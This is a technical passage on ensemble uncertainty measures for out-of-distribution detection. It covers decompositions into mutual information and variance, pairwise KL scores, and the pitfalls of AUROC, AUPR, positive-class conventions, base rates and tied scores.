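Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropy of an ensemble's mean prediction, $H(\mu)$, is at least as large as the average entropy of its members, and the difference between the two measures spread.

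### The entropy identity

Start with the entropy of the mean and write the $\mu_c$ outside the logarithm as the average of the members' probabilities:

$$H(\mu) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c p_{mc}\ln\mu_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c p_{mc}\left(\ln\frac{p_{mc}}{\mu_c}-\ln p_{mc}\right).$$

Splitting the bracket gives

$$\underbrace{H(\mu)}_{\text{entropy of the mean}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\mu)}_{\text{mutual information}},$$

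where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Mutual information is therefore the average KL divergence from each member to the mean. It is zero only when all members agree.

Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a class from its probabilities. Mutual information is the average amount of information that the class alone gives about which member we picked, hence the name. If $M$ members are each certain of a different class, the class identifies the member and mutual information reaches its maximum, $\ln M$. Five members therefore can't score above 1.61 nats, even with a thousand classes.

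Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed the same divergences without dividing by $M$, so their disagreement measure ranks inputs in the same order as mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the identity to a 1965 textbook on information theory and credit Smith and Gal (2018) with popularising it in machine learning. Machine learning researchers usually call the average entropy of the members' predictions aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

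### The quadratic identity

The law of total variance from the previous section, summed over the classes, has the same form:

$$U(\mu) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + V, \qquad U(p) = 1-\sum_c p_c^2.$$

Here $U(p)$ is the probability that two independent draws from $p$ give different classes, and the total variance $V$ replaces mutual information. The table shows the entropy identity and the total variance for the earlier input A, whose members predict (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), and for input B, whose members predict (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45).

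| Quantity | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Average member entropy | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| **Mutual information** | **0.19** | **0.37** |

| **Total variance** | **0.18** | **0.16** |

B has much higher mutual information than A but slightly lower total variance. Merging B's first two classes into one and its last two into another shows why. B's members become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which clearly disagree more than A's. Merging doubles the total variance, from 0.16 to 0.32, but leaves mutual information at 0.37, because KL divergence depends on the ratios $p_{mc}/\mu_c$ and both classes in each pair have the same ratios.

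In general, if a class is split into $k$ subclasses and every member divides the class's probability equally among them, the class's contribution to the total variance shrinks by a factor of $k$, while its contribution to mutual information stays the same. Suppose half the members predict a dog and half predict a cat. If the labels divide dogs and cats into breeds, the variance can be small even though the members disagree just as much.

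Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that the two identities are the same law of total variance with different notions of distance. Both measures of spread are the average of a convex function $\varphi$ over the members' predictions minus its value at the mean prediction. This difference is mutual information when $\varphi(p)=\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$ and total variance when $\varphi(p)=\sum_c p_c^2$. The curvature of $\varphi$ determines how much a given difference in probability counts. It is constant for the sum of squares and $1/p_c$ for the negative entropy, which is why Toure and Stephens's score divides by the class mean.

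They also bound how far the measures can drift apart. Suppose there are two classes, every member's probabilities lie between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and $v$ is the variance of either class's probability. Then

$$2v \le \text{mutual information} \le \frac{v}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, mutual information is between 2 and 3.1 times $v$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can be up to 50 times $v$, so the rankings can differ much more.

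### How confidence hides disagreement

The effect of curvature is easiest to see in logits. With two classes, let $a_m$ be the gap between member $m$'s two logits, so that $p_m = 1/(1+e^{-a_m})$. Let $s^2$ be the variance of these gaps across members, and let $p$ be the mean probability. The slope of $p_m$ with respect to the gap is about $p(1-p)$. If $s$ is small, each member's probability therefore deviates from the mean by about $p(1-p)$ times its deviation in logits, and

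$$v \approx p^2(1-p)^2s^2.$$

Mutual information is approximately half the index of dispersion, as Toure and Stephens found. With two classes that is $v/(2p(1-p))$, so one of the two factors cancels:

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p^2(1-p)^2s^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)s^2}{2}.$$

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) proves this second formula. For example, two members with logit gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 have probabilities of 0.622 and 0.818, so $p = 0.72$ and $s^2 = 0.25$. The formula gives 0.025, and the exact mutual information is 0.024.

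Both scores thus discount logit disagreement when the average prediction is confident, and variance does so more severely. This table shows how much of the score remains, relative to $p = 0.5$, when $s^2$ stays the same:

| Mean probability | Mutual information | Probability variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
| 0.999 | 0.0040 | 0.000016 |

Confident members can therefore differ widely in their logits and still get a low score. Members with logit gaps of 5 and 10 are five times as far apart as those in the check above, but their mutual information is only 0.0022 nats, about a tenth as much, and the variance of their probabilities is about 860 times smaller. If an OOD input pushes every member towards the same class with high confidence, either score can miss it. These low scores could also help if confident members differ just as widely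 in their logits on ID inputs.

The formula also shows that mutual information is closely tied to ordinary confidence. Bernardino and Aparicio point out that $p(1-p)$ rises and falls with the entropy of the mean. If the logit variance were small and equal for every input, mutual information would rank inputs in the same order as that entropy. It adds information only where the logit variance differs between inputs.

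### Comparing members in pairs

Mutual information compares each member with the average, but the average may resemble none of them, as when half the members are sure of a 4 and half of a 9. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that the average is therefore a poor substitute for the true model. They suppose instead that any of the members could be the true one, and average the KL divergence over all pairs:

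$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j).$$

$K$ is the expected pairwise KL divergence. Gillis and colleagues leave out the pairs that compare a member with itself, which multiplies $K$ by $M/(M-1)$ and doesn't change how inputs are ranked if $M$ is fixed. $K$ is 0.42 for input A and 0.88 for input B, so their order is the same as under mutual information.

Gillis and colleagues object to the cost, which they put at the order of $M^2C$ operations, compared with $MC$ for scores based on entropies, means or variances. But that is the cost of computing the double sum as written. Schweighofer and colleagues prove that

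$$K = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\mu) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p_m),$$

where the added term is called the reverse mutual information. Every divergence on the right involves the mean, so the cost is again of the order of $MC$. For 500 members, this takes 1,000 divergences instead of 249,500.

A more serious difficulty is that $K$ has no upper bound. Alamri and colleagues give the example of two members that predict (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first assigns zero probability to a class to which the second assigns 1/3, so the reverse mutual information is infinite, and therefore so is $K$, while mutual information is only 0.13 nats. In theory a softmax never outputs exactly zero, but rounding can produce a zero, and even a tiny nonzero probability for one class can produce a very large score.

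The same sensitivity may help when members are confident. When the logits differ little, $K$ is about twice the mutual information and ranks inputs in the same order. For the members with logit gaps of 5 and 10, $K$ is 3.8 times the mutual information, so their disagreement counts for more in $K$. The ImageNet tests by Schweighofer and colleagues mildly favour $K$ for OOD detection.

Alamri and colleagues also object that the reverse term includes the divergence between the ordinary mean and the normalised geometric mean, which they regard as a systematic effect rather than real disagreement. This divergence is zero when all members agree, so it cannot create a high score on its own, but it can change the ranking of inputs on which members differ.

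### Do the terms measure what their names suggest?

The identities hold for any table of probabilities, so the dispute is about what to call the terms. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Suppose a learner in a two-class problem considers every probability of the positive class, from 0 to 1, equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues regard this as complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only 28% of the maximum. A learner reaches the maximum by giving half the weight to a probability of 0 and half to a probability of 1, which rules out everything in between.

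Schweighofer and colleagues reply that the split learner should score highest. They imagine a machine with a button that lights either a red or a green lamp, and always the same one. Before the first press, choosing the wrong model would give the worst possible prediction, and a single press would show which model is right. In their view, the score should depend on how much the plausible predictions differ, not on how many there are. The ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* treats both positions as well grounded. Using spread to detect OOD inputs means adopting the view of Schweighofer and colleagues, since such a detector can only measure differences between predictions.

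Variance also ranks conflict above ignorance, since it is 1/4 for the split belief and 1/12 for the evenly spread belief. The same objection therefore applies to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which uses the variance of each class on the grounds that it avoids the faults of mutual information.

Mutual information must rise when a belief spreads out around an unchanged mean. It equals the entropy of the mean, which stays the same, minus the average member entropy, which falls because entropy is strictly concave. Both papers also mistakenly claim that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, but the example Wimmer and colleagues give compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

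Like Sale and colleagues, they are right that a uniform shift in the predictions can change mutual information. Alamri and colleagues prove that, among measures built from a convex $\varphi$ as above, only those with a quadratic $\varphi$ avoid this. They attribute the difference to the chosen loss, since squared error leads to variance and logarithmic loss to entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) likewise derives the measure from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong.

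For OOD detection, the interpretation of the other term, average member entropy, matters more. If it measured only noise in the data, it should not change just because an input is unfamiliar. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on increasing shares of CIFAR-10. Average member entropy started high and fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the data stayed the same.

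They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and used irregular polygons as OOD inputs. For a deep ensemble, the polygons raised both average member entropy and mutual information. When the members were instead drawn from a normal distribution fitted around a single trained network, almost all of the increase was in mutual information. The source of the members therefore partly determines whether unfamiliar inputs increase disagreement between members or uncertainty within each one.

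Bickford Smith and colleagues explain such results by treating both terms as estimates. Average member entropy estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information estimates how much uncertainty that data would remove. In simple models with exact Bayesian updating, they found that these estimates could be far off when there were few observations. In their tests, mutual information was a worse estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty than the entropy of the mean, but it was better at choosing new training examples.

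The two terms are also correlated in practice. According to ICLR Blogposts, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the terms. The term labelled aleatoric detected OOD inputs about as well as the one labelled epistemic. The small-scatter formula partly explains the correlation, because mutual information contains the factor $p(1-p)$, and the members' own entropies also depend on it.

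Defenders of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reply that it needs a more careful definition. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and others defended it in 2026 by treating it as relative to a stated setup. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) defines aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the predicting model, and epistemic uncertainty as the extra uncertainty from using that model instead of the true one. Under this definition, average member entropy does not have to match the noise in the world.

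Alamri and colleagues use a two-class problem with known true probabilities to illustrate the need to specify the set-up. Networks with one or two hidden units gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data did not reduce this excess uncertainty, so it looked aleatoric, but wider networks removed it.

They also add a term for the divergence between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities, which an ensemble cannot compute from its own predictions. If every member makes the same mistake, this divergence is large, while mutual information, total variance and $K$ are all zero.

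## Measuring detection: ROC curves, precision and recall, and which class is positive

To compare two scores, researchers run both on a test set of inputs labeled ID or OOD and count the mistakes. The result depends on the detector, the threshold, the share of ID inputs in the test set, and which class the researchers call positive. The choice of positive class varies between papers, and sometimes within one paper without explanation.

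### Counts at one threshold

Let ID be the positive class. The detector then needs a score that is high for ID inputs. Since spread is high for OOD inputs, the score has to be the negative of the spread. An input with a total variance of 0.01 scores −0.01 and ranks above one with a total variance of 0.18, which scores −0.18. The detector accepts every input whose score reaches the threshold and rejects the rest. Suppose a test gives these counts:

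| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ID inputs | 8,550 | 450 |
| 1,000 OOD inputs | 400 | 600 |

The true positive rate $T$, also called recall, is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, here 0.95. The false positive rate $F$ is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, here 0.40. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, here 8,550 out of 8,950, or 0.955.

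### From one threshold to all of them

Lowering the threshold accepts more inputs of both kinds, so $T$ and $F$ rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $T$ against $F$ for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for a random score.

This area equals the probability of ranking a random ID input above a random OOD input, which was the earlier definition of AUROC. To see why the two agree, set the threshold at the score $t$ of one ID input. Without ties, $F(t)$ is the share of OOD inputs that score higher, so $1-F(t)$ is the share that score lower. Averaging over the ID inputs gives

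$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{ID}}[F(t)].$$

FPR95 describes a single point on the curve, the value of $F$ where $T$ is 0.95. In the table it is 0.40.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The usual estimate of the area under it, AUPR, is average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each positive input when inputs are ranked from highest score to lowest. AUPR-In treats ID inputs as positive and uses the negative of the spread as the score, while AUPR-Out treats OOD inputs as positive and uses the spread.

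The two areas respond to different mistakes. Here are two invented detectors, each tested on four ID and four OOD inputs:

| | Inputs from lowest spread to highest | AUROC | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | OOD, ID, ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, OOD | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Detector Y | ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, OOD, OOD, ID | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Both detectors put 12 of the 16 pairs in the right order. With detector X, one OOD input has the lowest spread of all, which can happen when every member makes the same confident mistake. That input ranks ahead of all four ID inputs, so the precisions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. With detector Y, the members disagree most on an ID input, which lowers only the last precision, giving 1, 1, 1 and 1/2. For a detector based on spread, AUPR-In therefore falls most when the members agree on OOD inputs, and AUPR-Out when they disagree on ID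 inputs.

Like AUROC, both AUPRs depend only on the ranking. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, object that such areas therefore don't measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. A wide gap is useful because even a badly placed threshold can still separate them. Two of their networks had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.999 for mutual information, but the gaps, measured by KL divergence on two other scores, were 27 and 1,360. These divergences are calculated from bell curves fitted to the scores, so they depend on how well the curves fit.

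### What changes when OOD is positive

Calling OOD positive requires reversing the sign of the score as well as the labels. Write $S$ for the score of an ID input and $E$ for that of an OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that

$$P(S>E)=P(-E>-S),$$

so AUROC stays the same. Someone who swaps the labels but forgets the sign gets one minus the AUROC, and a detector at 0.90 appears to be at 0.10.

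The other measures change when OOD is the positive class. In the table of counts, recall becomes $1-F=0.60$, the false positive rate becomes $1-T=0.05$, and precision becomes 600 out of 1,050, or 0.571. The 95% operating point also moves, because the threshold now has to reject 95% of OOD inputs. The false positive rate at that point is the share of ID inputs that the same threshold rejects.

If a weak detector accepts a fraction $T$ of ID inputs and $F=T^2$ of OOD inputs at every threshold, its AUROC is 2/3. With ID positive, $T=0.95$ gives a false positive rate of 0.90. With OOD positive, rejecting 95% of OOD inputs means $F=0.05$ and $T=0.22$, so the detector rejects 78% of ID inputs, a false positive rate of 0.78. A paper could call either number "FPR95". *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) names several studies that cite one another yet use the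 two calculations interchangeably without saying so.

Raina avoided the problem by renaming the measure. With OOD as the positive class, Raina reported the false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate. True negatives are then accepted ID inputs and false negatives are accepted OOD inputs, so the figure equals FPR95 with ID as the positive class.

### How precision depends on the mix of inputs

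Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of the test set that belongs to the positive class. With ID positive and $N$ inputs in total, the detector accepts $bNT$ ID inputs and $(1-b)NF$ OOD inputs. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bT}{bT+(1-b)F}.$$

The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that an accepted input is ID equal the odds before detection multiplied by $T/F$:

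$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{T}{F}.$$

With $T=0.95$ and $F=0.40$, acceptance multiplies the odds of being ID by 2.4. Rejection multiplies the odds of being OOD by $0.60/0.05=12$. The same detector can therefore have very different precisions:

| Test set | Accepted | Precision, ID positive | Rejected | Precision, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ID, 1,000 OOD | 8,550 ID, 400 OOD | 0.955 | 450 ID, 600 OOD | 0.571 |
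| 1,000 ID, 9,000 OOD | 950 ID, 3,600 OOD | 0.209 | 50 ID, 5,400 OOD | 0.991 |

$T$ and $F$ are the same in both rows because each describes a single class, so changing the number of inputs in the other class affects neither the rate nor the ROC curve. This assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) states explicitly in its example of two test populations. In a deployed system, the kinds of OOD input may change along with their number. If the new inputs are harder to detect, $F$ rises and the ROC curve changes.

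### How ID came to be the positive class

The usual reason for making ID the positive class is that the system acts on the inputs it accepts. In a car, for example, the classifier labels each accepted object, and the car relies on that label. Precision is then the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and so the share that the classifier had any basis for judging. It depends on the mix of inputs, because the same detector accepts more unfamiliar objects on a road that has more of them.

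With OOD positive, precision is the share of alarms that are real, which matters most to whoever has to inspect the rejected inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the softmax probability of the predicted class as a detector. They wrote that the positive class must be specified because the base rate strongly affects AUPR, and they reported AUPR with each class as positive, alongside the values for a random detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly alters the image to raise its top probability. They treated in-distribution inputs as positive and used the false positive rate at 95% recall as a main result, but also reported AUPR with in-distribution inputs as positive (AUPR-In) and with out-of-distribution inputs as positive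 (AUPR-Out).

Liang and colleagues also reported a detection error, $0.5(1-T)+0.5F$ at $T=0.95$, which is 0.225 for the detector in the table of counts. Even a perfect detector has an error of 0.025, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs by design. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) used the same measures for an ensemble but defined detection error as the minimum over all thresholds, which is zero for a perfect detector.

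Later papers go both ways:

| Source | Convention |
|---|---|
| Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* | both AUPRs, with AUPR-In as the central one |
| Nandy and colleagues | OOD positive |
| *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) | ID positive for AUROC, but AUPR-Out as the reported AUPR |
| Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* | OOD positive; "AUPR" means AUPR-Out |
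| *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey | ID positive |
| Raina | OOD positive, with a note that the literature disagrees |
| *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) | ID positive |

Nitsch and colleagues call AUPR-In central because it describes how well a detector identifies ID inputs, but their own test shows a risk in relying on it. They trained on road users and other objects from driving datasets and treated the whole ImageNet test set as OOD, although it may contain cars. A detector that confidently accepts an ImageNet car as ID is arguably right, but under these labels it counts as a mistake near the top of the ranking, where AUPR-In is most sensitive. They considered the overlap small, and it was the same for every method they compared.

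### Reading an AUPR beside its base rate

A score that ignores the input accepts the same share of each class, so $T=F$ and the formula gives a precision of $b$ at every threshold. The expected AUPR of a random score is therefore about $b$, though it is higher with very few positives. For example, the expected average precision is 0.29 for one positive among ten inputs. When ID inputs make up 90% of a test set, a random score has an AUPR-In of about 0.90.

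For the weak detector with $F=T^2$, the area has a simple form:

$$\text{AUPR-In}=\int_0^1\frac{b}{b+(1-b)T}\,dT=\frac{b\ln(1/b)}{1-b}.$$

AUPR-In is 0.26 when ID inputs make up 10% of the test set, 0.69 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%, while AUROC remains 0.67. At 90%, AUPR-Out is 0.16, not far above its base rate of 0.10. The high AUPR-In hides that the detector misses most OOD inputs unless it also rejects a large share of the ID ones. AUPR-Out shows both problems, since missed OOD inputs reduce its recall and false alarms reduce its precision.

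The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel contain the same pattern:

| ID data / OOD data | AUROC | AUPR-In (random) | AUPR-Out (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews / product reviews | 0.95 | 0.99 (0.89) | 0.60 (0.11) |
| Newspaper words / weblog words | 0.61 | 0.88 (0.86) | 0.30 (0.14) |
| CIFAR-10 / scenes and random noise | 0.96 | 0.88 (0.24) | 0.98 (0.76) |

The weblog and CIFAR-10 tests both have an AUPR-In of 0.88, which is barely better than chance on the weblog words but a strong result on CIFAR-10. Most inputs in the CIFAR-10 test are OOD, so random guessing would give a high AUPR-Out rather than a high AUPR-In.

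*CODE-II* (2025), which describes a dataset of heart recordings, suggests dividing AUPR by the base rate $b$. An AUPR of 0.60 is then 12 times the random value when 5% of recordings are positive, but only 1.2 times when half are. This helps with rare classes, but the ratio cannot exceed $1/b$. For the film reviews, even a perfect AUPR-In would be only 1.12 times the random value. Another option is to calculate the fraction of the distance from $b$ to 1 that the AUPR covers. This fraction also changes with the base rate. For the detector with $F=T^2$, it is 17% at a base rate of 0.1 and 48% at 0.9.

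No rescaling replaces the base rate, so a paper should report it alongside AUROC and AUPR. $T$ and $F$ at the chosen threshold are also useful, because readers can put them into the precision formula with the base rate they expect. A result from Choi and colleagues is hard to interpret without the base rate. With half the classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and the other half as OOD, a binary classifier had the lowest AUROC in their comparison, 0.610, but the highest AUPR, 0.717, well above the next highest, 0.339. Perhaps nearly all the inputs it scored as most likely to be OOD were in fact OOD. A different base rate or positive class for that method could also explain the numbers, but the table doesn't give the base rates needed to tell.

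AUPR-In and AUPR-Out can disagree about which detector is better, even with a balanced test set. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10 test images and about as many shrunken TinyImageNet photographs, which served as the OOD inputs. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 0.456 to 0.255 and raised AUPR-Out from 0.899 to 0.936, but AUPR-In fell slightly, from 0.897 to 0.890. This is probably because ODIN improved the ranking overall but left more OOD images among the inputs with the very highest scores.

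### Does imbalance make AUROC misleading?

Hendrycks and Gimpel's second reason for reporting AUPR was that AUROC is not ideal when the base rates of the classes differ greatly, and AUPR adjusts for this. Saito and Rehmsmeier had argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) that ROC plots can mislead readers when negatives far outnumber positives. A false positive rate of 1% looks small on the plot, but with a million negatives it means 10,000 false positives.

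McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the conclusion that AUPR is therefore the better measure for comparing models. Let $A(t)=bT+(1-b)F$ be the share of all inputs that score above $t$. One minus the precision is $(1-b)F/A$, and averaging over the positive inputs gives

$$\text{AUPR-In}=1-(1-b)\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{ID}}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right].$$

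The AUPR formula differs from the AUROC formula only in the constant $1-b$ and the division by $A$. Dividing by $A$ multiplies the false positive rate by 100 where the detector accepts 1% of inputs, and by 2 where it accepts half. AUPR therefore gives the most weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, regardless of class balance.

McDermott and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of inputs that are next to each other in the ranking but in the wrong order. Swapping any such pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPR more when the pair is near the top. In the earlier example, moving detector X's first ID input above the OOD input ahead of it raises AUROC by 1/16 and AUPR-In by 0.125. Moving detector Y's last ID input up one place also raises AUROC by 1/16, but it raises AUPR-In by only 0.018.

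Their theorem states this for every two such pairs, which is too strong. Suppose a ranking starts with 10 OOD inputs, followed by 19 ID, one OOD, one ID and finally 100 OOD, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. Swapping the inputs at ranks 10 and 11 raises the precision at the ID input from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of 0.009. Swapping those at ranks 30 and 31 raises the precision at the ID input there from 20/31 to 20/30, a larger gain of 0.022. The exception requires many OOD inputs, the negatives here, at the very top of the ranking. A spread detector could produce that if its members agreed on a whole group of OOD inputs.

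McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparisons without a particular use in mind, and also where false negatives are the more serious mistake. They recommend AUPR where false positives are more serious and fairness between groups is not a concern. For OOD detection, this advice depends on which class is positive. Suppose the more serious mistake is accepting an OOD input. With ID positive, this is a false positive, which favours AUPR-In. With OOD positive, it is a false negative, which favours AUROC over AUPR-Out. The earlier warning about high values of AUPR-In still applies, because a measure can rank detectors sensibly when all its values lie between 0.9 and 1, but readers may mistake a weak detector for a good one.

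The condition about fairness matters when a test set combines several sources. In simulations by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and selecting models by AUPR improved the ranking mainly within the group with 5% positives. By the same reasoning, a detector chosen by AUPR-In on data from two hospitals might improve mostly at the hospital with fewer OOD scans.

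They found 424 publications that claimed AUPR is better under imbalance, of which 167 cited nothing for it. Later papers are divided:

- Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also conclude, from simulations and a case study, that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance.
- *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and warns against confusing imbalance with the cost of mistakes.
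- *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither area is always preferable, and adds that neither shows the workload caused by false positives.
- *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the older claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.
- *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because a small false positive rate can still produce many false detections. It rejects AUPR as well, in favour of measuring recall under a limit on the share of false detections.

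The objection about many false detections is correct for a system in use, where someone has to deal with them, but it is weaker for comparing detectors on the same test set. At a fixed recall and base rate $b$, precision falls whenever the false positive rate $F$ rises, so the two put the detectors in the same order. When AUROC and AUPR rank the detectors differently, it is because they weight the recall levels differently, and the weights for AUPR depend on $b$.

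Which detector has the higher AUPR can therefore depend on the mix of ID and OOD inputs. Suppose one detector's only mistake is to rank a tenth of the OOD inputs above all ID inputs, and another's only mistake is to rank half of the ID inputs below all OOD inputs. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, their AUPR-Ins are 0.76 and 0.71. With 10% ID inputs, they are 0.33 and 0.54, so the order reverses. The AUROCs are 0.90 and 0.50 in both cases. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on predicting missing connections in networks, found that conclusions from a balanced test set may not hold for an imbalanced one. It still recommends AUPR, on a test set with a realistic imbalance.

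AUROC is the safer main measure for general comparisons of OOD detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* also recommends it, with AUPR as a secondary measure. In that benchmark, one detector of changes over time had an AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than chance, but an AUPR of 0.556, slightly better than the 0.5 baseline for balanced classes, so reporting AUPR alone would have made it look mildly useful.

### Tied scores and the gaps between points

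Spread scores can tie, although confidence in theory does not. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17. If every member is this confident about the same class, the variance for that class is exactly zero, whether the input is ID or OOD. Scores that only compare the members' top classes produce even more ties. When mutual information is computed as the difference between two almost equal entropies, rounding errors can determine how inputs are ranked.

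Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, and that 600 of the ID and 200 of the OOD inputs have zero spread. The other 400 ID inputs all have less spread than the other 800 OOD inputs. A program that sorts the scores may leave tied inputs in the order of the data file, which changes the result:

| Order of the tied inputs | AUROC | AUPR-In |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs first | 0.92 | 0.92 |
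| OOD inputs first | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Treated as one group | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Only the last row describes a property of the detector. No threshold can separate the tied inputs, so AUROC counts each tied pair as half, and the precision-recall curve should add all the tied inputs in one step.

Ties can also make a 95% operating point unattainable unless the detector rejects every input. With ID positive, the detector accepts all the tied inputs and 350 more ID inputs, which gives an FPR95 of 0.20. With OOD positive, it has to reject at least 950 OOD inputs, but 200 OOD inputs are tied at the lowest possible spread. Any threshold that rejects those 200 also rejects every other input, so the false positive rate is 1.

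A large tied group leaves a gap in the precision-recall curve, and software fills such gaps differently. Average precision adds rectangles:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})P_n,$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$th threshold. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with straight lines instead. In the example, the first real point has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75. Average precision adds $0.6\times0.75=0.45$ for this stretch. A line from the conventional starting point, with recall 0 and precision 1, adds 0.525 and raises AUPR-In from 0.77 to 0.84. No detector using this score could achieve that, because accepting a random part of the tied group gives a precision of about 0.75, however small the part.

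The correct way to fill a gap is to interpolate $T$ and $F$ linearly, as if inputs in the group were accepted at random, and then calculate precision from the formula. Suppose 10% of inputs are ID, and half of these rank first while the other half tie with every OOD input. Over the second half of the recall range, a straight line adds 0.275 to the area, while the correct curve adds 0.10. Average precision adds only 0.05, so it can be too low. *Precrec*, which describes software for drawing these curves, criticises existing tools for neglecting important aspects of the calculation.

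## Theory: when models disagree away from their training data

Ensemble members that fit the same training data must agree on that data, but they need not disagree elsewhere. For linear regression, the disagreement between plausible models has an exact formula, which depends on the features and the prior as well as the training inputs. Disagreement between very wide neural networks follows a similar formula, which shows why spread can detect OOD inputs and how it can fail.

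### Bayesian linear regression

A linear model turns an input into a list of features, $\phi(x)$, and predicts their weighted sum, $f(x)=\phi(x)^\top w$. Give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $v_0$, and assume that the training labels $y$ contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the rows of $\Phi$ hold the features of the training inputs, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

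$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-\Phi w\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2v_0}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This expression is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is normal, and the quadratic terms give its inverse covariance:

$$S^{-1}=\frac{1}{v_0}I+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi.$$

Uncertainty about the weights then contributes a variance of

$$V(x)=\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)$$

to the prediction. The labels change the posterior mean but not $S$, so the spread depends only on which inputs the training set contains.

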